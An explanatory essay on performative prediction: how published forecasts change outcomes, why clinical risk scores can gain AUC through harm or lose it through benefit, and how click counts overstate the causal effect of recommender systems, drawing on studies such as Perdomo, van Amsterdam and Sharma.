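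Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's proof with a drawing of a square. The forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the resulting outcome runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left to the top right contains every point where the forecast equals the outcome. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

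This works even for a self-negating forecast. If a forecast of θ leads to a traffic jam with probability 0.9 − 0.7θ, higher forecasts lead to fewer jams, but a forecast of about 0.53 still leads to jams on about 53% of days.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that only one forecast can come true, or that the outcome will be good. In Merton's story of the sound bank, a published forecast that the bank will survive could come true, and so could a forecast that it will fail. An accurate forecast can therefore be one of several that would have been accurate if published, each with a different result for the depositors.

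Continuity can also fail, for instance when a decision depends on a cut-off. Suppose a school gives extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%. Among a group of similar pupils, 70% graduate with help and 40% without it. If the school predicts below 50% for all of them, they get help and 70% graduate. If it predicts 50% or more, they get no help and 40% graduate, so no single forecast for the group can match the result it produces.

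Varying the forecast at random can make the average forecast match the graduation rate again. Suppose the school predicts 49.9% for a randomly chosen third of these pupils and 50% for the others. The third with the lower forecast get help and 70% of them graduate, compared with 40% of the rest, so 50% graduate overall. The average forecast is almost exactly right, but anyone who compared the two groups would notice that the pupils with the slightly lower forecast did much better.

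### Calibration without explanation

The 1954 results showed that a matching forecast exists, but not how to find one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster that can randomize its forecasts can find one efficiently, without knowing how people will respond or assuming that their response changes continuously with the forecast.

His standard is also stricter than a match on average. A multicalibrated predictor's forecasts match observed frequencies within many groups and at many forecast levels. For example, among girls at one school with a forecast of 70%, about 70% should graduate. Formally, the forecaster chooses a collection of test functions c(x, p), where x is a person's features and p is the forecast. For every function, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be close to zero. The 1954 standard is the special case in which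 the only test function is the constant 1.

One suitable algorithm works through people one at a time. For each new person, it looks for a forecast at which the errors of all earlier forecasts cancel out, giving the most weight to errors where both the person and the forecast were similar. If no such forecast exists, it chooses 0 or 1. After the algorithm has learned from n people, the final predictor makes each prediction with a rule picked at random from the n forecasting rules produced along the way. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as when nobody reacts to the forecasts.

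For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo proves that such a predictor is also performatively stable. But it can still score poorly on performative risk. It can pass every calibration test in a very large collection while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

His simplest example has no features. If the forecaster publishes a probability p of 0.5 or less, the event happens with probability p + 0.01. If p is above 0.5, the event happens with probability p − 0.01. Every forecast is therefore wrong by 0.01. The forecaster can make these errors cancel by publishing 0.5 half of the time and a number very slightly above 0.5 the other half. The event then happens in 51% of the cases with the lower forecast and about 49% of the cases with the higher one.

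A calibration test could detect this only by treating the two forecasts differently. Perdomo considers tests that are continuous in the forecast, which means they treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. He can therefore make the result of any such test as close to zero as he likes by moving the two forecasts closer together.

The expected squared error is about 0.25, almost the highest possible in this example. Because the forecasts hardly vary, they give no information about when the event happens. Always publishing 1 would make the event happen 99% of the time, and always publishing 0 would make it happen 1% of the time. In both cases, the error would be 0.01.

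The idea behind the proof is easier to see without the jump at 0.5. Suppose the event always happened with exactly the probability that the forecaster published. Every forecast would then be perfectly calibrated, whether the forecaster always published 0.5, with an error of 0.25, or always published 1, with no error. Calibration data would make the forecaster look always right and wouldn't show that the forecasts were producing the outcomes.

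In both versions, people respond to forecasts far more strongly than they usually do in practice, and Perdomo's theorem shows only that such a case is possible. The gap between the stable forecast and the best possible one is much smaller in the flour example, where people respond half as strongly. There, the stable forecast scores 0.24 and the best possible score is 0.20.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately. The example doesn't really support this as general advice, because publishing 0 and publishing 1 have the same squared error but lead to opposite outcomes. If the event is a patient's death, almost every patient dies after one forecast and survives after the other. The forecaster therefore needs some other standard to decide which way to steer, or whether to steer at all. Perdomo recognizes part of this problem, noting that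 the choice of error measure should reflect the wider goals of a prediction.

### When a trial group responds differently

An operator who doesn't know how people will respond could try the system on a small group first, but that group may respond differently from everyone else. Suppose the newspaper tests its flour forecasts in one town, where people stock up as before, and finds that publishing 1.0 gives an error of 0.20. It then publishes the same forecast across the country, where shopkeepers read it and order extra flour. If the chance of a shortage is now 0.9 − 0.5θ, the shops run out in 40% of weeks, and the error is 0.60.

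Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove upper limits on how much worse a model can do in a population than in the sample that trained it, when the sample, the population or both may react to its predictions. The limits hold even if nobody knows how people react, provided the reaction is continuous and not too strong. In the worst case the proofs allow for, the sample's reaction makes the predictions come true and the population's reaction makes them false, as in the flour trial. The paper's own example is a routing app that its developer tests in San Francisco and then releases across the Bay Area.

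The limits get weaker as more people in the sample change in response to predictions. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A job centre that uses predictions to help more of its current clients can guarantee less about how well its model will work for new ones.

They illustrate the size of the problem with German employment records. In a sample of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816, or about 3%, had at least one recorded feature change after 14 days. With 95% confidence, the model's error, measured as logarithmic loss, would be at most 0.30 higher in the population than on the sample. Ordinary sampling uncertainty accounted for only 0.01 of this, and the rest came from allowing for people's reactions. Always forecasting 50% gives a loss of about 0.69, so 0.30 is a very loose guarantee.

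The figure is loose partly because the method assumes so little about how people react. It is an upper limit, and the true gap could be close to zero. The exercise only illustrates the method, since a proper application would need records of past predictions, which are rarely available.

Rodemann and colleagues also advise an operator who wants the strongest guarantee to release the model it trained before anyone reacted, and to use the later data to estimate how strongly people react. Retraining on the changed sample weakens the guarantee, but each round of changes provides more information about how the population is likely to react.

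### Influence that somebody wants

People often use predictions because they want to change outcomes. Perdomo calls the influence of social predictions "a feature, not a bug", since we predict health problems to prevent them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of such a system. Suppose a school predicts a 40% chance of graduating for each pupil in a group, and 40% would graduate without extra help. The expected squared error without that help would be 0.24. With extra help, 70% graduate and the error rises to 0.30. Someone who judged the system by its accuracy would conclude that it did worse, even though 30 more pupils in every hundred graduated.

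*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) summarizes two responses to this problem that Khosrowi discusses. The "appraisal" view is that a prediction's influence may be good. The "mitigation" approach is to counteract that influence by anticipating how people will respond and adjusting the model. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal may let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility, while mitigation may give up real benefits.

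Khosrowi's worry about credibility seems right when the forecast itself is the means of influence. A newspaper that wanted to prevent shortages could publish a forecast of 0 every week, which would keep them down to 30%. But the forecast would be false, and readers who noticed might stop paying attention, which would end the newspaper's influence.

But wanting a system to influence outcomes is no reason to count a better score as success. If the system changes outcomes, its operator should judge that influence as an intervention, by asking whether people are better off than they would have been without it. In the flour example, publishing 0 prevents the most shortages but has the worst score in the table, while publishing 1.0 causes the most shortages but has the best score.

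Judging an intervention also requires comparing it with no intervention, which performative risk does not do. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) points out that the framework compares models that are all in use and has no case in which nobody uses a model. Publishing a forecast of 0 is not the same as publishing nothing. If the shop would run out in 50% of weeks without any forecast, publishing 0.6 causes shortages in an extra 10% of weeks and publishing 1.0 causes them in an extra 30%. If it would run out in 70% of weeks without a forecast, publishing 0.6 prevents some shortages, but the performative risk of each forecast is the same in both cases.

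The school can avoid some of the conflict between accuracy and benefit by stating whether its forecast is for outcomes with or without extra help. A forecast of a 40% chance of graduating without extra help is about Y(0), and it can be correct even if 70% of the pupils graduate after getting help. The school can then judge the forecast and the help separately. To do so, it needs to know how similar pupils do without help, but if it helps everyone below a cut-off, its current records include no similar pupils who went without.

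## What accuracy after deployment does and does not show: the medical case

Once doctors use a risk score to decide whom to treat, the score's accuracy depends partly on how the treatment affects patients. Its AUC can then rise because acting on the score harmed patients, or fall because it helped them.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines when this happens in a deliberately simple setting. A model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as surviving for six months, from a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Before the hospital had the model, its doctors ignored that feature and treated either everyone or no one (the historical policy, π₀). Under the new policy, π_f, they treat a patient only if the predicted probability of the outcome, f(x), is above a threshold λ. The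 threshold lies between the predictions for the two groups, so the new policy changes the treatment of exactly one group.

If the outcome is good, such as survival, the policy treats the patients with the best prospects, as a hospital might when a treatment is scarce or hard to bear. If the outcome is bad, such as a heart attack, it treats the patients at highest risk.

A model with its threshold is "self-fulfilling" in their sense if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before (AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀)). It is "harmful" for a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. Both definitions are narrower than the everyday words. A self-fulfilling model only has to rank patients at least as well as it did before deployment, so its stated probabilities can be badly wrong, and it may even have helped patients. Harm refers only to the predicted outcome,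 not to side effects or costs.

### A model that gains accuracy through harm

In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. It reserves radiotherapy for those expected to live longest, assuming the side effects are justifiable for them. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they keep the radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it would have helped most.

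We can put illustrative numbers on this, with 100 patients in each group.

| Policy | Slow tumours: survive | Slow tumours: die | Fast tumours: survive | Fast tumours: die | Average survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: treat everyone | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 60% | 0.60 |
| After: treat only slow tumours | 70 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 45% | 0.75 |

When a model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher predicted survival and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one. Before deployment, these shares are 70/120 (58%) and 50/80 (62.5%), which average 0.60. After deployment, they are 70/90 (78%) and 80/110 (73%), which average 0.75.

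Thirty more patients die, and the AUC rises because all thirty were in the group with the lower predicted survival. Someone who saw only the AUC would think the model had improved.

In this example, radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so the opposite policy would have been much better. If the hospital had treated only the fast-growing tumours, average survival would have stayed at 60% and the AUC at 0.60, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

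Doctors do sometimes use prognosis this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The example shows that such policies exist, but not that the Manchester score harms anyone, since treatment may really be futile for those patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues tested whether the problem needs extreme assumptions by calculating outcomes for many combinations of group size, baseline risk and treatment effect. They found harmful policies with a rising AUC at ordinary effect sizes, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The calculation doesn't estimate how many real models have this problem.

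### A model that loses accuracy through benefit

Suppose none of a hospital's patients take a preventive drug, and 50 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. The hospital then introduces a model that identifies the high-risk group. Doctors give those patients the drug, and their heart attacks fall from 50 to 20.

Total heart attacks fall from 70 to 40, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.50. Before deployment, the high-risk group had 50 of the 70 heart attacks (71%), and the low-risk group had 80 of the 130 patients without one (62%). Afterwards, each group has half of the heart attacks and half of the patients without one, so the model's ranking is no better than chance. If the drug worked better and cut the high-risk group's heart attacks to 10, the AUC would fall to 0.40.

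A hospital that withdrew the model because of its poor AUC would bring back the 30 heart attacks the model had helped prevent.

### Reading a change in AUC

In this setting, three facts are enough to tell whether the model helped: whether the outcome is good or bad, whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and whether the AUC rose or fell. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the eight combinations in a table. The version here leaves out cases where nothing changed.

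| Predicted outcome | Who gets treatment now | Old policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, such as a heart attack | High-risk patients | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | High-risk patients | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Good, such as survival | Patients with good prospects | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Good, such as survival | Patients with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

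The pattern arises because only one group's treatment changes. The AUC rises if the outcome becomes more common in the group with the higher score or less common in the group with the lower score. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital withdrew treatment from the patients with lower predicted survival, so the AUC could rise only if fewer of them survived.

If a treatment helps everyone, we can't tell from the change in AUC whether patients did better. The AUC always rises if doctors reserve such a treatment for patients with good prospects, because the gap in survival widens, and always falls if they reserve it for high-risk patients, because the gap narrows. In both cases, the model helped if doctors previously treated no one, because some patients gained a useful treatment, and did harm if they previously treated everyone, because some patients lost it. Treatments that help everyone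 may be common. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of cholesterol-lowering medication, which they expect to help high-risk patients most but to benefit everyone to some degree.

The table is hard to apply directly to a real hospital. Doctors usually treated some patients before the model arrived, often for reasons related to their risk. Introducing a model can then add treatment for some patients and remove it for others, and these changes can have offsetting effects on AUC. The proofs also assume that the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues do not cover other kinds of features or historical policies that vary between patients, which they leave to later work.

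Even where the assumptions hold, anyone who can calculate the new AUC already has the patients' outcomes, so they could compare survival in each group before and after deployment. That would reveal the harm more directly than the table would. The table is more useful as a warning about reports that give only the AUC.

### Why calibration reacts differently

Calibration does worsen after deployment in both examples. The radiotherapy model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. The heart attack model predicts a 50% risk for the high-risk group, but only 20% have a heart attack.

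Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, the treatment did not change or had no average effect on the outcome. The forecast for each group matched the group's outcome rate before deployment, so if the same forecast also matches the rate afterward, the rate cannot have changed.

"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" concludes that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, which seems too strong. If the hospital used the model to give radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours, survival would stay at 70% and 50%, and the model would remain perfectly calibrated. But 100 patients would avoid the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. The theorem shows that such a model did not change the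 outcome it predicts, but it may still have been useful in other ways.

When calibration fails, the direction of the error can suggest whether a new policy helped or harmed patients. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours was 30 percentage points lower than predicted, and heart attacks in the high-risk group were 30 points less common than predicted. If nothing else had changed, these differences would be the effects of the new policies. But sicker patients or a badly fitted model could also produce such errors.

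Retraining removes this warning sign. If the cancer hospital fits a new model to its latest records, the model will predict 70% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. Both forecasts are correct, so the hospital keeps withholding radiotherapy from the same patients, and its next records confirm the forecasts. The new model is performatively stable, perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.75, but 30 more of every 200 patients die than under the original policy. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the new model was never calibrated on the records from when everyone received treatment.

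### Updating a model after it has changed care

Hospitals often update a model when its accuracy falls, assuming that patients or medical practice have changed. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that a fall can also be a sign of success. The better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They suggest that refitting may not always be the best response, and that developers should include treatments in the model.

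In the heart attack example, suppose doctors give the drug to anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. After a year of successful treatment, the hospital retrains its model on the new records, and the model now predicts a 20% risk for both groups. Doctors stop giving the drug, and the high-risk group's heart attack rate returns to 50%. Doctors resume treating that group after the next update and stop again after the following one.

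*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) calls this naive updating. The new score estimates risk when doctors are using the old score, but they stop seeing the old score once the new one replaces it.

Suppose a score correctly identifies a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. The hospital's data show that these patients were taking the drug when their scores were calculated, and that few of them later needed emergency admission. A new score fitted to those data will underestimate the drug's danger.

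Liley and colleagues prove that repeated naive updating can settle on a performatively stable score or alternate between two values, like the forecasts of traffic jams. Even if the scores settle, they will not generally be the ones that prevent the most bad outcomes with the available resources.

They also construct a case in which a better method of fitting the model lowers its measured performance after deployment, so a hospital might reject a real improvement. Among other simplifications, their analysis assumes that each update uses a fresh group of similar patients and that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way. The results therefore show what can happen, but not how often it happens in hospitals.

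### A simulation with intensive-care records

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, tried to measure the problem by simulation, using data from 130,000 patients in two large hospital systems. They divided the records into ten periods of equal length. They trained a model on one period to predict death, simulated its use in the next, and then retrained it. To simulate successful treatment, they changed a fixed share of the model's correctly predicted deaths to survivals.

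They set each version of the model to flag 90% of the patients who died. When 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, the model had an AUC of 0.74 after one retraining and wrongly flagged 73% of survivors. A model whose warnings had no effect had an AUC of 0.82 and wrongly flagged 56%. Performance roughly stabilized after a few rounds of retraining.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) gives the published version's result as a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining. These losses appear to be relative, since a fall from 44% to 27% is a relative loss of 39%.

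A model that predicts one outcome can also affect the training data for another. In a second scenario, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helped doctors prevent acute kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had occurred within 72 hours of a kidney injury, so preventing the injury could also prevent the death. When 5% of correct kidney warnings worked, 18 of these patients survived in the simulation, and the new model's specificity was 58% instead of 63%. When half of them worked, 185 survived and specificity was 54%. The AUC changed much less, from 0.86 to 0.83 at most.

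In a third scenario, doctors used both models at once. Acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition, which can make the other prediction out of date. Among 23,053 predictions, when doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings, 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions became invalid. When they acted on 75%, 5,841 kidney predictions and 6,962 mortality predictions did. Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating a patient's predictions whenever treatment changes. These counts depend heavily on their assumption that any action on one prediction invalidates the others.

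The main figures for retraining include the effects of neglect as well as successful treatment. Vaid and colleagues assumed that doctors would sometimes neglect patients with low scores, so they changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals to deaths. Because most patients survive, this small percentage can add about as many deaths as treatment prevents. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients die, and that the model flags 90 of them and correctly leaves 400 survivors unflagged. If 5% of correct warnings work, doctors prevent four or five deaths, and neglect adds four.

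The added deaths may also matter more for specificity because they occur among patients with low scores. A model that has to flag 90% of deaths may need a lower threshold to include them, which produces more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining can impair a model even without neglect. But their main results combine the effects of saved patients and added deaths, so the drop from 44% to 27% can't be attributed to saved patients alone.

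Vaid and colleagues tested two corrections. One gave the model an input showing whether a doctor had acted on an earlier prediction for that patient, and the other removed patients from the training data if a doctor had done so. Neither fully restored specificity. Removing patients also leaves fewer examples of severe illness to learn from. Both methods require a record of which predictions doctors acted on, and Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to start keeping one immediately.

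Retraining can still be the right response to ordinary changes in patients or practice. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model of emergency admissions on records from 2018 to 2023. The average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Because the test used old records, the model's predictions could not have changed anyone's care. A hospital whose doctors act on the predictions has to find out before retraining whether the data changed for ordinary reasons or because of the predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that hospitals have little guidance on this, and that frequent updates can introduce new biases.

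### What hospitals should monitor

Studies of models in clinical use have often omitted the information needed to tell harm from benefit. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* reviewed 44 studies and found that 12 did not evaluate clinical outcomes, often reporting the model's predictive performance instead. Of the other 32 studies, 22 found an improvement in outcomes and 10 found none. How the models affected care is even less well documented. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a broader review, found that only 13 records (4.7%) reported verified measures of workflow or process.

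The simplest addition is to monitor which treatments patients receive. A hospital can record each patient's score, whether a doctor saw it, and what treatment followed, then compare treatment at each level of risk before and after deployment. In the radiotherapy example, this would show that patients with fast-growing tumours had stopped receiving radiotherapy. If neither treatment nor other care has changed, the score is unlikely to be the reason for a change in outcomes.

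Hospitals also need to monitor outcomes, including those of patients who go untreated because of the model's predictions. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment helps, but other things may change at the same time. Suppose better nursing raises survival by 10 percentage points in both tumour groups during the year in which the hospital restricts radiotherapy. Survival with fast-growing tumours then falls from 50% to 30%, which looks like a loss of 20 points. At a similar hospital that still treats everyone, survival with these tumours rises from 50% to 60%. Comparing the two hospitals gives the true loss of 30 points.

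For this reason, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, which gives some randomly chosen care-givers access to the model and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of the other care-givers' patients. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that a randomized trial typically takes a year or more, by which time the model may be out of date. A trial of one version also may not settle whether the next one is safe. Measuring AUC is quicker, but it can't show whether patients are better off.

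The hardest thing to monitor is the risk that patients would have without treatment, which is Y(0) if the treatment is the action. Doctors need this figure to decide whom to treat, but most models are fitted to records in which some patients received the treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated these patients intensively. If doctors had sent them home because of this prediction, more of them would probably have died.

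A current example is QRISK3, which doctors in the United Kingdom use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. It estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, but its developers ignored statins that people started taking during those years. Someone may therefore get a low score partly because similar people later took statins.

Adding treatment to the model as another input doesn't solve this. Van Geloven and colleagues tried it with PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gave a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15%. When they changed only the entry for medication to "no", the predicted risk fell to 11%. People on the medication were more likely to have health problems that the model did not include, such as an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, so the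 lower figure doesn't mean that she should stop taking it. Fitting the model only to people who weren't taking the medication would probably give her about 11% again, for the same reason.

They recommend that a model meant to inform a treatment decision estimate the patient's risk under each treatment option, which they call "prediction under interventions". Its developers should also state which patients and treatment conditions the predictions apply to. Estimating risk under each option requires suitable data and assumptions about why some patients received treatment and others did not.

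Liley and colleagues suggest a more direct method, in which the hospital calculates no score for a holdback group of patients and uses their outcomes to update the model. But these patients lose any benefit from the score. In the heart attack example, ordinary care meant no drug, so every 100 high-risk patients in the holdback group would have 30 more heart attacks than if doctors had seen their scores. That may be acceptable while doctors are unsure whether the drug works, but it is much harder to justify once they know it does.

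## Recommendations credited with choices people would have made anyway

Withholding a song recommendation harms a listener far less than withholding a risk score can harm a patient, so online companies can observe uninfluenced behaviour more easily than hospitals can. Yet many of the best-known figures for what recommenders achieve come from counting what users do after they see a recommendation. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) collects several of these figures. Netflix stated that 75% of what people watched came from some sort of recommendation. YouTube reported that 60% of the clicks on its home screen went to recommendations, and online media often repeat a 2006 statement by Amazon's chief executive that about 35% of the company's sales came from recommendations.

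These figures are all recorded provenance. We can't tell from them how much viewing or buying would disappear if the companies removed their recommendations.

### How a recommender gets credit

The simplest way to assign credit is to attribute a visit or purchase to the recommender if the user got there by clicking a recommendation. Many companies also use an attribution window, a set period after the user is shown an item, and credit the recommender if the user clicks, buys or plays the item within that period.

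Suppose an online shop recommends a tent to 1,000 people. Without the recommendation, 10 of them would buy it each day for the next week. The recommendation causes 20 more purchases on the first day and 5 more over the following six days. With a one-day window, the shop credits the recommendation with 30 purchases, 20 of which the recommendation caused. With a seven-day window, the shop credits it with 95, 25 of which the recommendation caused. The longer window adds the 5 delayed purchases, but also 60 that would have happened anyway. No window of a day or longer gives the correct total of 25.

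A recommendation can also get credit for clicks that another part of the same site would have received. Jannach and Jugovac describe a new method for recommending articles on Google News that raised the click-through rate (the share of exposures that lead to a click) by about 30% among relatively active users. But the extra clicks came from elsewhere on the page, and the site as a whole got no more clicks than before.

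### Correlated demand and always-takers

The overcount can be large because recommenders select items that people already want. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of someone who visits Amazon to buy winter gloves, sees a winter hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. This person might well have searched for a hat next anyway. People interested in the gloves tend to be interested in the hat too, which Sharma and colleagues call correlated demand. Amazon uses such correlations to choose items for its "Customers who bought this also bought" list.

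Vlontzos and colleagues call users always-takers if they would play a song or album with or without a recommendation. For these users, Y(1) and Y(0) are both 1. In the opening example, 450 of the 600 clicks came from always-takers if the recommendation discouraged nobody from clicking.

A standard recommender learns only from people who saw a recommendation, so it estimates p₁, the probability that a user will choose an item after seeing it. This probability is the sum of two parts:

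p₁ = p₀ + τ,

where p₀ is the probability that the user would choose the item anyway and τ is the effect of the recommendation. As with the keen users earlier, a recommender that picks the highest p₁ may do so because p₀ is high, even if τ is small.

Suppose a music site can recommend one album to Ana. There is an 80% chance that she will play her favourite band's new album anyway, and a recommendation would raise this to 85%. There is a 10% chance that she will find and play an album by a band she has never heard of, and a recommendation would raise this to 40%. The recommender picks the favourite band's album because 85% is higher than 40%. The site will probably log a success, even though this recommendation adds 5 percentage points to the chance that Ana plays the album and the other would have added 30.

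The estimates in the example are already exactly right, so a more accurate model wouldn't fix this. The model predicts the wrong quantity. The survey *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) notes that most recommenders choose items this way and ignore the possibility that users may act regardless. Some researchers therefore build recommenders that try to maximize τ, which they call uplift. Another survey, *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), makes the same point about marketing, where a company has little reason to spend money on "voluntary buyers", who would buy anyway.

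### Sudden visits to Amazon products

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know how many clicks on Amazon's recommendations came from people who would have found the product anyway. They couldn't turn the recommendations off to find out, so they searched browsing records for events that would serve a similar purpose.

Their data came from users of the Bing Toolbar, a browser add-on, who had agreed to share their browsing history. After removing bots and sellers, the researchers had 23.4 million visits by 2.1 million users to 1.38 million Amazon products between September 2013 and May 2014. Amazon's web addresses contained a code showing how each visitor had reached the page, so they could separate clicks on recommendations from direct visits, such as those from a search.

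About 30% of all product page views came through recommendations. The share was just under 30% for books and over half for shoes and clothing. During the winter holidays it fell to about 25%, perhaps because people were looking for particular gifts.

To separate out the clicks that the recommendations caused, Sharma and colleagues begin with a single product, such as the gloves, and a product that Amazon recommends on its page, such as the hat. They write the number of clicks from the gloves to the hat as

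r = ρ(v − v′) + σv′.

Here v is the number of visits to the gloves page, and v′ is the number of those visits that might have led to the hat even without the recommendation. Visitors counted in v′ click on the recommendation at a rate σ. Sharma and colleagues call these "convenience" clicks, because the recommendation only gives the user an easier route. The remaining visitors, who would not have reached the hat without the recommendation, click on it at a rate ρ, the causal click-through rate.

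Nobody can see v′ in a log. But suppose a television programme mentions the gloves and visits to their page jump, while interest in the hat stays the same. Then v′ doesn't change, and the parts of the equation that contain it cancel when we subtract an ordinary day from the day of the jump. This leaves

ρ = (change in r) / (change in v).

Suppose the gloves page normally gets 100 visits a day, 12 of which lead to a click on the hat. On the day of the programme it gets 600 visits and 27 clicks. The extra 500 visits produced 15 extra clicks, so ρ is 3%. At that rate, the recommendation causes at most 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, or 25%. This is a maximum because we assume that none of the 100 ordinary visitors would have found the hat without the recommendation.

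This is an instrumental-variable method. An instrument changes people's exposure to something and affects the outcome only through that exposure. Here the instrument is the jump in visits, which exposes more people to the recommendation for the hat. If the programme had also praised the hat, the method would fail, because the programme itself would have caused some of the extra clicks by making people want the hat.

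The researchers looked for shocks, days on which a product got at least five times its usual number of visits and at least five times the previous day's number. They found 4,774, affecting 4,126 products. To check that demand for the recommended products had stayed flat, they measured direct visits to those products over the same week and discarded the shock if these varied by more than 30% of the jump in visits to the first product. They kept about nine in ten shocks.

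Most shocks involved fewer than 100 visits and led to no clicks on recommendations, so the researchers pooled the results. The causal click-through rate was about 3%, and recommendations had caused about 25% of the clicks on them in the week before each shock. Sharma and colleagues conclude that at least 75% of this activity would probably have occurred without the recommendations. If the 25% share held across Amazon, recommendations would have caused about 8% of all product page views instead of 30%.

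A convenience click can still help the user by getting them to the hat sooner. The study measures only additional visits, so it doesn't count the time saved.

### How firm the Amazon estimate is

The calculation depends on shock visitors being as likely to click as ordinary visitors who wouldn't have found the hat otherwise. In the glove example, 12% of ordinary visitors and 3% of shock visitors click, and the method attributes the whole difference to convenience clicks. But people who come to see one product from a television programme may be less inclined to browse. If they are half as likely to click as ordinary visitors who wouldn't have found the hat otherwise, the right value of ρ for an ordinary day is 6%, and the recommendation may have caused up to half of the clicks.

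Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is a local average treatment effect, meaning that it strictly applies only to users who respond to shocks. They found that shock visitors were somewhat more likely than usual to be people who often looked at that category of product, which is evidence against a general lack of interest. But this doesn't settle how willing those visitors were to click on something else once they had seen what they came for.

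The researchers checked some other explanations. A discount on the first product could make the recommended ones look expensive, but they found no noticeable price change in 30 products they checked by hand. Leaving out the holiday season or visits from websites that advertise deals made little difference.

The test for flat demand could bias the estimate in either direction. In the glove example, direct visits to the hat could vary by up to 150 without failing the test, while the estimate depends on only 15 extra clicks. Any rise in demand for the hat that the test missed would make ρ too high. With the loosest version of the test, which let direct visits vary by as much as the jump itself, ρ was about 4%, so tightening the test changed the estimate only modestly. But a stricter test also favours products whose recommendations get few visits. Those recommendations may be less interesting,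 which would make ρ too low.

The sample was also unusual, with products that were more popular than average and a disproportionate number of e-books. The causal estimate covers only the "also bought" list, which wasn't personalized, and the researchers couldn't reliably identify purchases. The method estimates what would happen if one product page lost its recommendations. If the whole site lost them, users would probably search more, so Sharma and colleagues expect the total effect to be smaller than their estimate.

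Given these uncertainties, "at least 75%" seems too firm. The study gives good reason to think that counting clicks greatly overstates the effect of these recommendations, but the exact share could be quite different for ordinary visitors.

### Comparing the estimate with field experiments

Sharma and colleagues compare their 8% estimate with an experiment reported in *Case study on the business value impact of personalized recommendations* (Belluf, Xavier and Giglio, 2012). A Latin American shopping site randomly assigned 600,000 users to receive recommendations or not for a month, and recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. If recommendations cause 8% of a site's page views, adding them to a site without any should raise page views by about 9% (0.08/0.92). If they caused 30%, the rise would be about 43%. The experiment fits 8% much better than 30%, although the close match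 may be partly luck because the two sites may differ.

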